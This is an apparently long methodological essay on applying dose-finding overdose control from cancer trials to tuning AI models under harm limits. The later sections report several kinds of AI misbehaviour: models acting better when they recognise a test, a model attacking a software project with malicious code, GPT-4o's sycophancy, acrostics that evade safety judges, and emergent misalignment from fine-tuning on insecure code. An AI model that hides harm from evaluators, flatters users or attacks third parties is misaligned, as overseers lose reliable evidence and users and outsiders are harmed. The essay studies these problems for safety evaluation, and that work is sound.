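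Decoding parameters, which control how randomly a model picks each word, may be a poor choice of dose. *Code Red!* (2025) used optimisation software to adjust four of these parameters, trying to make ten models as harmful as possible on programming tasks. After ten steps per model, the replies were hardly more harmful than on the first try. But *SafeTune* (d'Aloisio, Williams and colleagues, 2026) significantly reduced harmful replies by tuning decoding parameters and the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. The setting that penalises repeated words mattered most. Both studies were limited, however. *SafeTune* tested one very small model on two prompts, and the ten steps in *Code Red!* were few for a search of four parameters. A team should first check in a sandbox that a parameter affects harm at all.

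A system prompt has no natural scale. In *Embedding by Elicitation*, Lin, Letham and colleagues (2026) therefore have a language model propose a few features, such as how strictly a prompt controls the format of answers, and score every prompt from 0 to 1 on each. A GP uses these scores to select a promising combination, and the language model then writes a prompt to match.

With a harm limit, this method would need two extra checks. The finished prompt may miss its target scores, so the team would have to score it again and confirm that it was still admissible. The method can also choose new features in each round, which changes the distances between prompts, so an excess probability could fall without any new evidence about harm.

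How smoothly accuracy changes with a prompt's meaning also varies by task. *SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly prompts stop having similar accuracy as their meanings move apart. On two of three tasks the similarity in accuracy faded quickly, and on the third it extended about four times as far. A length-scale from one task is therefore weak evidence for another, and harm may not follow the same pattern as accuracy.

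### What current methods limit

Most published searches treat harm as a score to reduce and don't limit which configurations they may test. The evolutionary search by d'Aloisio and colleagues keeps a population of 20 configurations and combines and alters the best ones over 15 generations. It scores each configuration on five replies to one dangerous prompt.

*Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Abdulkadir, 2025) tuned the guardrails around a model without changing the model itself. Four safety instructions, each on or off, and three filter modes gave 48 configurations. Testing all of them took 7,200 prompts, because each configuration received 50 requests for malware, 50 attempts to bypass the model's safety rules (jailbreaks) and 50 harmless requests. Standard optimisation software found settings about as good with 1,470 prompts, using 720 to try 24 configurations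 and 750 to recheck the best five. It minimised a weighted score, with 40% each for malware and jailbreaks and 10% each for harmful replies to harmless requests and for delay.

Both searches ran offline, so the lack of a harm limit put no users at risk. But neither could have enforced a strict limit. The observed harm rate moves in steps of 20 percentage points with five replies, and in steps of 10 with Abdulkadir's ten prompts of each type, which is too coarse to check a 1% limit.

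Abdulkadir's results also show how a search can optimise the wrong thing. The same classifier filtered the replies and judged them, as he acknowledges. The "mild" filter replaces any reply with a risk score of 0.5 or more with a standard refusal, yet the judge still counted 90% of jailbreaks as successful under this filter alone. If the judge also used a cut-off of 0.5, all of those "successes" must have been refusals. A search guided by such a score could reject good settings and accept bad ones. The filter's labels are also misleading, because the "strict" mode blocks only replies that score at least 0.8 and so blocks less than the mild one.

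Other methods enforce a limit on something other than the next setting. Entesari and Fazlyab allow at most 5% of safety examples to get worse during training. An example counts as worse if the model's loss on the correct safe reply rises by more than 0.1, and a rise of 0.1 makes that reply about a tenth less likely.

A count like this is hard to use in training because it changes in jumps, so the method replaces it with a continuous overestimate. If the loss on an example rises by Δ, the example contributes max{0, 1 + 10(Δ − 0.1)}, which is 0 when the loss has not changed and 1 when it has risen by the threshold of 0.1. The average contribution must stay at or below 0.05. At each training step, the algorithm makes the smallest change to the ordinary update that keeps the average on course to meet this limit.

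With half the training data harmful, the small Qwen model trained with the method on the sentiment task gave harmful replies to 34.0% of test prompts, compared with 54.6% after ordinary training. Accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 95.7%. On a mathematics task, the method again kept harm close to its original level, but accuracy was 26.7% instead of 63.3%. The limit is relative to the old model, so it doesn't lower the 35% rate of harmful replies that model already had. Each step also estimates the limit from a small sample, and sampling errors can let the model exceed it.

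*A Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) limits the probability that each reply is harmful. The operator sets the limit, such as 1%. A classifier labels each possible reply, and examples with known labels show how often the classifier is wrong. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that a reply labelled harmless is actually harmful.

Suppose the classifier misses 10% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If 2% of all replies are harmful, a reply labelled harmless is actually harmful 0.2% of the time, which is within the limit. If 20% are harmful because many users are attacking the system, the figure rises to 2.6% and the system has to choose another reply. The operator supplies this overall share, so a guess based on quiet periods could be too low during an attack.

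The labelled examples also help to train the classifier, so it looks more reliable on them than it would be on new replies. Kim and colleagues correct for this by counting the labels the classifier would give if its output shifted slightly, which produces an upper bound on the probability of harm. In experiments, they report outcomes up to 28 times safer than earlier methods for production planning, up to 140 times safer for reinforcement learning and up to 3 times safer for language generation, at similar performance.

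The 5% in Entesari and Fazlyab's method and the 1% in this example are limits on harm, although both papers call them probabilities. They don't limit the chance of being wrong about an untried setting. A team could still use either method alongside overdose control, for instance to filter individual replies while searching for the best setting.

### The closest work to overdose control

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a use of safe Bayesian optimisation on a language model. Engineers have used related methods on physical systems. Stenger and colleagues, for example, cite a Lipschitz-based safe search that tuned a car's steering controller. Unlike most chatbots, such systems have a few numerical settings and sensors that measure the outcome directly.

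Lin and colleagues use a GP and an acquisition function on language models, but without a harm limit. Their search tested 30 prompts in batches of five on each of ten offline tasks. It was the best method or statistically tied with the best on all ten. They designed it for live experiments, where each result may take a long time to arrive. They warn that optimising one measure could weaken safety in ways nobody is measuring.

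The nearest match on safety is a training method rather than a Bayesian search. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, require every version of the model that training tries to stay within the harm limit on average. Their algorithm maximises

helpfulness + η × log(margin)

where the margin is the distance between the model's average safety score and the limit, and η sets how strongly the algorithm avoids the limit. Halving the margin always costs the same amount, so each further step towards the limit costs more than the one before. The algorithm uses a cautious estimate of the margin and never lets one update consume more than half of it.

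The experiment adjusted eight parameters of a model with 3 billion parameters over 300 steps and was repeated three times. None of the versions the cautious method tried exceeded the limit, according to the estimated margins. With an earlier method that guarantees safety only on average over training, 43.5% of the main versions exceeded it. The cautious method raised the helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74, while the earlier one reached 2.94.

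The proof, like SafeOpt's, requires a known safe start and a known bound on how sharply the results can change. The method also needs a lot of feedback. With 256 simulated judges per question, a full run used about 157 million judgements, far more than a team could collect from people.

Zhu and colleagues searched for a better system prompt for Ash, a mental-health chatbot, by testing prompts live on real and vulnerable people. The search ran for eight rounds, each lasting about 48 hours and comparing up to three new prompts with the current one. Clinical experts reviewed every prompt before it went live. Automatic monitoring could withdraw a prompt if the chatbot handled crises less well, and a prompt that did worse on safety checks could not become the new default.

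These protections are sensible, but they rely on expert judgement before a test and on measured harm after it has begun. Overdose control would add an explicit limit and, before each test, a calculated probability of exceeding it. Success was measured by whether users came back the next day, which is easy to record but only loosely connected to whether they felt better.

The measured gains of the winning prompts added up to a 29.4% improvement in next-day returns. Zhu and colleagues reduced this estimate to 13.2%, because a prompt that wins a noisy comparison usually owes part of its measured gain to chance. For the same reason, a setting that a team selects because it had few harmful results is probably somewhat more harmful than it looks, so the team should test it on a new cohort before wide release.

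### A run with 150 sessions per cohort

Suppose a travel company's AI assistant can change a customer's booking by itself if the change costs £20 or less. More expensive changes wait for a member of staff, and the company wants to raise the limit to £40, £80, £160 or £320. The harm event is a wrong change that staff have to reverse. Staff check every session, because good results would be weaker evidence of safety if the check were less reliable.

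The harm limit is 1% of sessions and the tolerance is 0.25. Each cohort consists of 150 sessions with 150 different customers. Under a uniform prior, the excess probability after a cohort is

- with no harm: 0.99¹⁵¹ = 0.22
- with one harm: 0.99¹⁵¹ + 151 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁵⁰ = 0.55

A setting therefore stays admissible after a cohort with no harmful sessions, but a single harmful session rules it out. This rule needs a cohort of at least 137 sessions. A cohort of 100 would be too small, because the excess probability would still be 0.36 even if no session were harmful.

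Independence matters as much as the number of sessions. If 30 customers had five sessions each, and outcomes from the same customer had a correlation of 0.2, the 150 sessions would contain about as much information as 83 independent ones. A clean cohort would then give an excess probability of 0.43.

Decisions based on a cohort of 150 sessions are also often wrong. With 600 sessions, a setting passes if it causes at most three harms, and the decision is much more reliable.

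| True harm rate | Passes with 150 sessions | Passes with 600 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 86% | 99.7% |
| 0.5% | 47% | 65% |
| 1% | 22% | 15% |
| 2% | 5% | 0.2% |

With 150 sessions, a setting at half the harm limit fails more often than it passes, but 600 sessions would expose more people to a bad setting. A setting with a true harm rate of 2% would cause 12 harms on average instead of three. The team could plan for 600 sessions and stop at the fourth harm, which at that rate would come after about 200 sessions. It would have to choose this rule in advance, because a single harm in the first 150 sessions would fail the setting under the 150-session rule. Harm limits far below 1% need far larger cohorts.

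These figures apply only to spending limits that have already been tried. With a separate uniform prior for each setting, a £40 limit has a 99% excess probability before its first session, even if the assistant has handled a million bookings perfectly at £20. To use the £20 results in judging £40, the team needs an assumption about how fast harm can rise between settings.

The company might assume that the harm rate at most doubles from one spending limit to the next, and it can look for evidence of this. Suppose the assistant harms 0.2% of customers with a £20 limit, and one session in ten involves a change costing between £20 and £40. If the assistant mishandles no more than 2% of those changes, raising the limit to £40 adds at most 0.2 percentage points, so the harm rate no more than doubles. To check whether the assistant stays within that 2%, the company can have it draft such changes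 for staff to approve, which exposes no customer to a mistake. The live trial can still provide further evidence, because drafts can't show how customers behave when a change takes effect at once.

Under the doubling assumption, £40 can exceed the 1% harm limit only if the harm rate at £20 is above 0.5%. If the company has checked 4,000 sessions at £20 and found eight harms, the probability that the rate is above 0.5% is 0.2%, so £40 is admissible. £80 is two steps up, so it can exceed the limit only if the rate at £20 is above 0.25%. The probability of that rate is 33%, so £80 is not admissible yet.

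The company now tries £40, and the first cohort is clean. Based on the sessions at £40 alone, the excess probability is 0.22, so £40 remains admissible. But the probability that its harm rate is above 0.5% is 0.47, so these sessions do not support a move to £80. A second clean cohort lowers this second probability to 0.22, and the company can then try £80.

The assumption about smoothness determines how long the company has to wait.

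| Largest possible rise in the harm rate per step | Clean sessions needed before the next step |
|---|---|
| Doubles | 276 |
| Quadruples | 553 |
| Rises tenfold | 1,385 |

If the first cohort at £40 had contained one harm, the excess probability based on that cohort alone would be 0.55, and the company would go back to £20. A GP would also use the data from the 4,000 sessions at £20, and with a long length-scale it would probably keep £40 admissible. A company that doubts its evidence about smoothness should judge £40 only by the results at £40 and accept that one unlucky session may end the trial of a good setting.

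### What to record and when to stop

Before the first trial, the team should write down:

- the harm event, the harm limit and the tolerance, and who chose them;
- the candidate settings, their scale and the evidence that the starting point is safe;
- the assumption about how fast harm can rise, and what supports it;
- the cohort size, how the team will assign sessions, and how many each person may contribute;
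- the exact versions of the model, system prompt, filters and tools.

The record made after each cohort should include the setting, the number of sessions, every harm and how staff found it, the usefulness score, and the excess probability of every candidate. If someone overrules the search, the record should also include the reason.

The team should pause the search and return to the safe start if:

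- any session causes a harm that the plan lists as too severe to repeat;
- a trial reaches a person or system that the plan did not include;
- the checks for harm fall behind the sessions;
- anyone changes the model, the system prompt, a filter or a tool, since earlier results may no longer apply.

The company should end the search without adopting a new setting if the total number of harms reaches a preset maximum. If the excess probability at the starting point rises above the tolerance, returning there is no longer safe, and the company should withdraw the feature or send every case to staff. Otherwise, the search ends when it has used its planned cohorts or when no admissible setting is likely to be usefully better than the best one so far. The company then tests the chosen setting on a fresh cohort and keeps the old configuration ready in case the results are bad.

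## Harm that is delayed, missed or hidden

The travel company assumed in its calculations that staff find every wrong booking change straight away. But a customer may notice the mistake only at the airport, the person checking may overlook it, or the assistant may behave better while it is being tested. A cohort with no recorded mistakes is then weaker evidence of safety, and the calculated excess probability is too low.

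### Patients who are still under observation

Severe side effects often take longer to appear than doctors can wait before choosing the next dose. Lin and Yin (2017), in *Nonparametric overdose control with late-onset toxicity in phase I clinical trials*, cite a review of 36 trials in which 57% of the severe toxicities were late-onset. They also describe a pancreatic cancer trial in which doctors observed each patient for up to nine weeks while a new patient arrived about every two weeks, so four or five earlier patients could still be under observation each time the doctors had to choose a dose.

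Waiting for every result makes a trial very slow, but the two obvious shortcuts both bias the estimate of a dose's toxicity. Ignoring pending patients makes the dose look too toxic, because doctors learn of a DLT as soon as it happens, whereas a patient without one stays pending until the observation period ends. The finished results therefore contain too many DLTs. Counting pending patients as unharmed makes the dose look too safe, because some of them may still have a DLT.

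Time-to-event designs give pending patients partial weight instead. The best known is the time-to-event CRM, which Cheung and Chappell introduced in 2000. In its simplest form, a patient's weight *w* is the share of the observation period completed so far. If the DLT probability is π, a patient who finishes without a DLT contributes a factor of 1 − π to the likelihood, and a pending patient contributes 1 − *w*π. A patient who started treatment today has a weight of zero and so does not affect the estimate.

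With a uniform prior and a harm limit *h*, the excess probability after *n* such patients is

((1 − *wh*)^(*n* + 1) − (1 − *w*)^(*n* + 1)) / (1 − (1 − *w*)^(*n* + 1))

Suppose three patients are halfway through and none has had a DLT. With a limit of 30%, the excess probability is (0.85⁴ − 0.5⁴) / (1 − 0.5⁴) = 0.49. It will fall to 0.24 if all three finish without a DLT.

This simple weight assumes that DLTs are spread evenly over the observation period. If only 30% of them happen in the first half, a patient at the halfway point should have a weight of 0.3, which makes the excess probability 0.59. A design with a tolerance of 0.5 would admit the dose under the simple weight but bar it under the correct one.

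### Filling in the missing outcomes

Lin and Yin's design estimates the timing of DLTs from the trial itself. It uses the Kaplan–Meier method, which estimates the share of patients still free of DLTs after each length of time, even when some are still under observation. If *S*(*u*) is that share after *u* days and the observation period is τ days, a patient who has gone *u* days without a DLT counts as

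(*S*(*u*) − *S*(τ)) / *S*(*u*)

of a DLT. This fraction is the estimated probability that the patient will have one before the period ends.

The worked example is based on a trial of the cancer drug sonidegib, with a target DLT rate of 33% and an observation period of about 90 days. When the thirteenth patient arrived, two of the first twelve had already had a DLT, after 29 and 65 days of treatment, and five were still pending. Eleven patients had reached 29 days, so the DLT-free share fell to 10/11 at that point. Seven had reached 65 days, so it then fell to 10/11 × 6/7, or 0.78. The pending patient who had completed 12 days therefore counted as 0.22 of a DLT. Three others had completed between 30 and 63 days, so only the second drop applied to them and each counted as 0.14. The fifth had completed 80 days and counted as zero, because nobody had yet had a DLT that late.

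Both DLTs and four of the pending patients were at dose 3, so its estimated toxicity depended heavily on how the design treated the pending results.

| Pending patients at dose 3 | DLTs | DLT rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 2 in 2 | 100% |
| Counted as unharmed | 2 in 6 | 33% |
| Counted as fractions | 2.65 in 6 | 44% |

The design then calculates the probability that the MTD is at or below each dose, and picks the dose whose probability is closest to 0.35. With the fractions, the probabilities were 18% for dose 2 and 73% for dose 3, so the next cohort got dose 2. Counting pending patients as unharmed would have given 9% and 58%, and the cohort would have got dose 3. The 0.35 is not comparable with EWOC's 0.25, because the probability here includes the chance that the dose is itself the MTD, and because the chosen dose's probability can exceed 0.35.

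None of the five pending patients went on to have a DLT, so the fractions turned out too high. The lower dose still looked like the better choice at the end, when five of 18 patients had had DLTs at dose 2 and four of nine at dose 3. The trial in this example took about a year, while waiting for every result before each decision would have taken more than two and a half years.

Lin and Yin also simulated 5,000 trials in each of twelve scenarios, with a three-month observation period, a new cohort about every two weeks, and 70% of DLTs in the second half of the period. They compared each design with a version that had complete results. The table shows how many more of the 36 patients received doses above the MTD because of the delay.

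| Design | Extra patients above the MTD |
|---|---|
| Lin and Yin's fractional design | 1.0 |
| Time-to-event EWOC | 2.5 |
| Time-to-event CRM | 2.9 |
| Bayesian optimal interval design with fractions | 7.0 |
| Time-to-event cumulative cohort design | 7.1 |

The last two designs did badly because they judge each dose only by its own results, so a late DLT at a lower dose can't affect decisions about the dose now in use. Lin and Yin's design also found the MTD most often in the first five scenarios. But its increase in overdosing was small partly because Lin and Yin recommend a more cautious dose-switching rule for the fractional version than for the version with complete results.

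Before the first DLT, the fractions add no information, because *S* equals 1 throughout and every pending patient counts as unharmed. Lin and Yin therefore wait for complete results until someone has had a DLT. For an AI system that harms fewer than 1% of users, this phase might last hundreds of sessions.

An AI search can also have far more results pending than a dose-finding trial. Lin and Yin's simulated trials started six cohorts in each observation period. A service that updates its setting every hour, with harms that take two weeks to appear, would make 336 updates in that time. It could try many bad settings before the first complaint arrived, so the team should base the pace of updates on how long the harm takes to appear, even if sessions accumulate quickly.

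Harm that appears after the observation period never enters the data. For example, Anthropic did not recognise a January 2026 test run as an incident until August, so a search with a six-month observation period would have recorded that run as harmless.

### When a check misses half the harm

Let the detection rate *d* be the probability that a harm is recorded if it happens. The chance of a recorded harm in one session is then *d*π, so each session without one multiplies the likelihood by 1 − *d*π. This is the factor for a pending patient, with *d* in place of *w*. With a uniform prior and a limit of 30%, three sessions with no detected harm give an excess probability of 0.24 if detection is perfect and 0.49 if the check catches only half of all harms. Unlike *w*, which rises to 1 over time, *d* does not increase with waiting.

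If the travel company's staff caught only half of the wrong changes, a clean cohort of 150 sessions would leave an excess probability of 0.47 instead of 0.22. The company would need 276 clean sessions instead of 137 to meet its tolerance of 0.25.

Large services can't have people read every session, so many use a language model to judge harm. Studies that compared such judges with human reviewers found very different error rates. In *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a study with 2,869 human-labelled responses, the judges missed 42% of the harmful responses to harmless-looking prompts and flagged 23% of the harmless responses. People labelled only 3.1% of the responses to these prompts as harmful, so the judges flagged almost eight times as many as people did.

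The judge in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) missed 26 harmful responses in a sample of 270. The paper's other figures imply that about 195 of the 270 were harmful, so the judge missed about 13% of the harmful responses. The paper gives a false negative rate of 9.6% because it divides the misses by all 270 responses. The judge in *SARSteer* (2025) did much better, missing only 3 of 186 unsafe responses.

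The last column below shows how many clean sessions the travel company would need with each judge, assuming that the company knows the detection rate exactly and that staff discard the false alarms.

| Judge | Harmful responses missed | Harmless responses flagged | Clean sessions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 137 |
| *SARSteer* | 2% | 14% | 140 |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | 13% | 13% | 159 |
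| *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, harmless-looking prompts | 42% | 23% | 239 |

These judges' detection rates vary with the content. If the rates were known and constant, even the worst judge would be usable. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found language models unreliable at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at spotting violence. The judges often disagreed about the same response. When Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, tested seven judges on Chinese responses to adversarial prompts, none had both the highest detection rate and the fewest false alarms. Two kinds of acrostic, which spread a message over the characters of several lines, lowered detection for all seven.

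Missed harm is a particular problem for tuning because changing a setting can also change how easily harm is detected. Suppose a new system prompt makes an assistant's bad financial advice sound more measured. If the judge now catches 40% of it instead of 80%, recorded harm halves while customers lose as much money as before. A search that avoids recorded harm will favour such a prompt. The team should measure the detection rate again at each new setting before relying on its results to try riskier ones.

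### Putting a prior on the detection rate

Suppose people find 20 harmful replies and the judge catches 16 of them. With a uniform prior, the posterior for *d* is a beta distribution with parameters 17 and 5, and its mean is 17/22, or about 77%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) make the same adjustment in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* by adding one success and one failure to the labelled results.

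A GP model can treat *d* as one more unknown. The likelihood of *r* recorded harms in *n* sessions at setting *x* becomes proportional to

(*d*π(*x*))^*r* (1 − *d*π(*x*))^(*n* − *r*)

Each posterior sample then contains a detection rate as well as a harm curve, and the statistician calculates the excess probability from the curves as before.

The results can determine the product *d*π very precisely without determining *d* or π separately. Suppose a service has a harm limit of 1% and records harm in 0.7% of sessions, over so many sessions that sampling error is negligible. The true rate is above the limit if the judge catches less than 70% of harms. If the judge caught 16 of 20 harmful replies labelled by people, the probability that the true rate is above the limit is 24%, with uniform priors on *d* and π. More sessions would not change this probability, but it would fall to about 0.1% if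 people labelled 200 harmful replies and the judge caught 160. Lee and colleagues likewise note that, with unlimited test data, the width of their confidence intervals depends only on the human-labelled set.

False alarms need a correction too. If *f* is the share of harmless sessions that the judge flags, then

true harm rate = (flagged rate − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

When harm is rare, a small error in *f* can change the decision. If 2% of sessions are flagged and the detection rate is 80%, the true harm rate is 0.6% when *f* is 1.5%, but just over 1% when *f* is 1.2%. Having people check every flagged session is safer, because it removes most of the false alarms and leaves only *d* to estimate.

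Estimating *d* from live sessions requires reading many of them. If 1% of sessions are harmful and the judge catches 80% of those, a random sample of 500 unflagged sessions will contain only one missed harm on average. Teams can instead test the judge on replies that someone has already recognised as harmful, but these may be easier to detect than the ones the judge misses in practice.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

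A check can also have a detection rate of zero for a kind of harm that nobody thought to measure. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, too eager to please. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the evaluations used to approve a launch tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update based on the users' response.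 The rollout finished on 25 April 2025. By the 27th, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and it began a full rollback the next day.

The sycophancy was probably present during the live comparison, but the metrics did not count it as harm. With *d* = 0, the factor 1 − *d*π equals 1 whatever the harm rate is, so the results do not change the excess probability from its prior value. More users in the comparison would only have given a more precise estimate of how much people liked the update.

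A search that maximises approval would have moved towards this behaviour. Part of the harm may also have been delayed. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over worrying behaviour even when the measurements look good. A team using overdose control could likewise let named reviewers remove a setting from the admissible set on judgement alone, though their approval should not be enough to add one.

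### Models that recognise a test

An AI system may also cause less harm in a test than it would in use. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a UK AI Security Institute test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) then tested eight models on 100 simulated cybersecurity tasks and measured how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, both newer Claude models, and zero for Opus 5.5.

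The newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also wrote much more often in their reasoning that they might be in an alignment test. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't confidently attribute the fall in attacks to better training. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about the explanation.

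There is also no reliable count of how often a model suspects it is being tested. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the task had been for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. In about 29% of transcripts from an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, tools that examine internal activity pointed to suspicions of being tested that the model had not written down, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*.

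A test can understate or overstate the harm a model would do in real use. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack in the simulated tasks, but its reasoning mainly cited practical obstacles, so it might do more harm where those obstacles are missing. GPT-6 Astra attacked in 32% of runs, but in 89% its output described the tool results as fabricated, and it might have attacked less often if the targets had seemed real.

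Asking the model whether its actions would do harm can't replace monitoring what it does. When Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the July incident with extra evidence that the target was a real person, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would do harm, but it continued to attack.

More testing can't remove this bias. Suppose a model does no harm when it recognises a test and otherwise behaves as it would in live use. If it recognises a share *a* of test sessions, the harm rate in testing is (1 − *a*)π, so recognition has the same effect as a failure to detect harm. If the model recognises 90% of tests, 150 clean test sessions give about as much evidence about live harm as 15 clean live sessions, and if it recognises every test, they give none.

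Delay, missed harm and recognition can also combine. Suppose that half of the harms have had time to appear, the judge detects 80% of those, and the model recognises 30% of tests. If these are independent, a harm has a 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 28% chance of being recorded. The travel company's clean cohort of 150 sessions would then leave an excess probability of 0.65 instead of 0.22. More sessions of the same kind would make the estimate of recorded harm more precise, but they can't show whether the chance of recording a harm is 28%, 50% or 5%. Estimating that chance takes different evidence, such as longer follow-up, human labels and sessions with real users.

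A team can compare its current configuration's harm rates in testing and in live use. This measures the gap at one setting, but the gap may be larger at another setting or with a newer model. The first live cohorts at a new setting should therefore be small, and the team should judge the setting by those cohorts' results even if it passed thousands of tests.

### When part of the safety constraint is unobserved

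Avery, Castro da Silva and Jensen (2026), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, deal with a different gap in the data. In their problem, a new treatment is safe if the patient does not end up much worse off than under standard care. If *Y* is the benefit and ω the largest acceptable loss, the constraint is

*Y*(new) − *Y*(standard) + ω ≥ 0

Each patient gets only one treatment, so doctors never observe *Y*(standard) for a patient on the new treatment. The algorithm uses a cautious estimate instead.

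1. Divide past data on standard care into two parts, and train a predictor of the outcome on the first.
2. Use the second part to find a margin large enough that in, say, 99% of all cases the real outcome was no better than the prediction plus the margin.
3. For each new patient, predict the outcome under standard care and add the margin.
4. Count a violation if the patient's actual outcome is more than ω below that figure.
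5. Adjust the caution of the search after each trial, as in the conformal method of Zhang, Park and Simeone.

The estimate uses up part of the allowed violation rate. If the team accepts violations in 5% of trials and the margin fails 1% of the time, the search has to target a violation rate of (0.05 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.01), or about 4%. With four such estimates in the constraint, the target falls to about 1%.

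The past data must also resemble the new cases, or the team must know how to reweight the data. If the new hospital has older patients, for instance, older patients in the past data should count for more. In experiments with a chemical reaction simulator, film ratings and invented curves, the method kept violations below the 10% that Avery and colleagues allowed. The guarantee failed when they used the wrong weights or ignored an early change in the population. When ω was small, the search often fell back on standard care.

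An AI team that wants each new setting to be no worse than the current configuration has a similar aim. But the algorithm observes the outcome of every trial immediately and correctly, and only the outcome under standard care is missing, so the method does not solve late or undetected harm. Avery and colleagues note that the constraint could include other estimated quantities. In principle, a team could estimate the true harm in a session from the judge's verdict, using human-labelled sessions to set the margin. Reweighting adjusts for a different mix of users or requests, so it would not correct for a model that recognises tests and answers the same request differently.

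The method also works better with graded scores than with rare yes-or-no harms. If the current configuration harms 0.5% of users, the cautious estimate for almost any session is that it would have done no harm. The constraint then depends only on whether the new setting caused harm in that session, so comparing it with the current configuration adds nothing.

Unlike doctors, AI teams can send the same request to both the new and the current configuration, show the user only the new one's reply, and have people compare the two single replies. The comparison does not show what the user would have done after reading the other reply, so detecting harm that develops over a long conversation still requires a separate group of users who stay on the current configuration.

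## Abrupt changes and rare, severe harms

Overdose control works best when nearby settings do similar harm, lower doses are safer, and harm is frequent enough to show up in the trials. Toxicity in cancer trials usually meets these conditions. In AI systems, harm can change abruptly between neighbouring settings or rise when a team lowers the setting it is tuning, and the worst harms may be too rare to show up in any search of practical size.

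### Harm as the share of bad data rises

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. If the examples contain one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as code with security flaws, the model may start to misbehave in unrelated conversations, for instance by giving dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The share of bad examples seems a natural choice of dose, and in Entesari and Fazlyab's experiment harm rose steadily with it.

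Other experiments found a threshold in the share of bad training examples. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples and varied that share. Mild misalignment appeared at 25% for subtly wrong health advice, but only at 75% for insecure code. The tests found none at 5% in either case.

The threshold also depends on the test. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked them eight questions, 100 times each. Without special instructions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time at every share of insecure code up to 90%. When a system prompt told it to write its answer as a Python string, which resembled the training data, the rate was 22.3% at a 20% share and 25.0% at a 90% share. Using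 only the plain questions in a search would have made every share up to 90% look about equally safe.

With the Python prompt, the average rate of misaligned answers rose smoothly with the share of insecure code, although most of the harm was already present at 20%. Results for single questions were less regular. When the model was offered one wish, misaligned answers sometimes became rarer as the share grew, and repeated training runs ruled out noise.

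The share may also be too crude a description of the setting. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters only on bad career advice and varied the number of examples. After training on all 5,900 examples, the model gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Training on a random 5% (295 examples) did at least as much damage, while training on 1% did little. But when the 295 examples were chosen by their estimated influence, the rate ranged from about 20% to 60%. A GP given only the number of examples would treat this threefold difference as noise.

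Evidence on small amounts of bad data is mixed. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on data from four subjects, with 10% to 90% of the data correct. They report in the results section that moral alignment first dropped noticeably when more than 75% of the data was incorrect, but in the discussion that misaligned outputs rose tenfold when 10% to 25% was incorrect. These findings contradict each other, so the study is little help in choosing a safe share of incorrect data.

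### A sudden onset during training

The number of training steps is another possible dose. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code for about 40 steps, saving copies along the way. They measured harm as the gap in alignment scores between each model and a version of it fine-tuned on secure code.

For DeepSeek-V3.1, the gap stayed near zero up to step 8 and then widened sharply. By step 8 the model had already learned 93% of the coding task, so stopping there would have sacrificed little coding performance. A search that tried steps 4 and 8 first would have produced two reassuring results just before the gap widened.

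The onset of harm also varied between runs. Qwen3-235B showed no significant harm up to step 24 in one training run, but only up to step 12 in another with a different random seed. A stopping point that was safe in one run may therefore be unsafe in another, so the team has to test the copy it intends to release.

Only two of the 12 models became misaligned in both runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. A team that mapped the harm curve on a smaller, cheaper model might have found no harm. However, Paulo and colleagues found misalignment in every model they trained on bad advice, including some with about 1 billion parameters, so small models are not safe in general.

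### Steering is smoother, with exceptions

The best evidence for a smooth response comes from steering strength. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) steered models towards 12 traits and topics, such as joy, evil and lying. At each strength, they collected 32 replies to each of 12 prompts, and another model judged whether the trait or topic was present.

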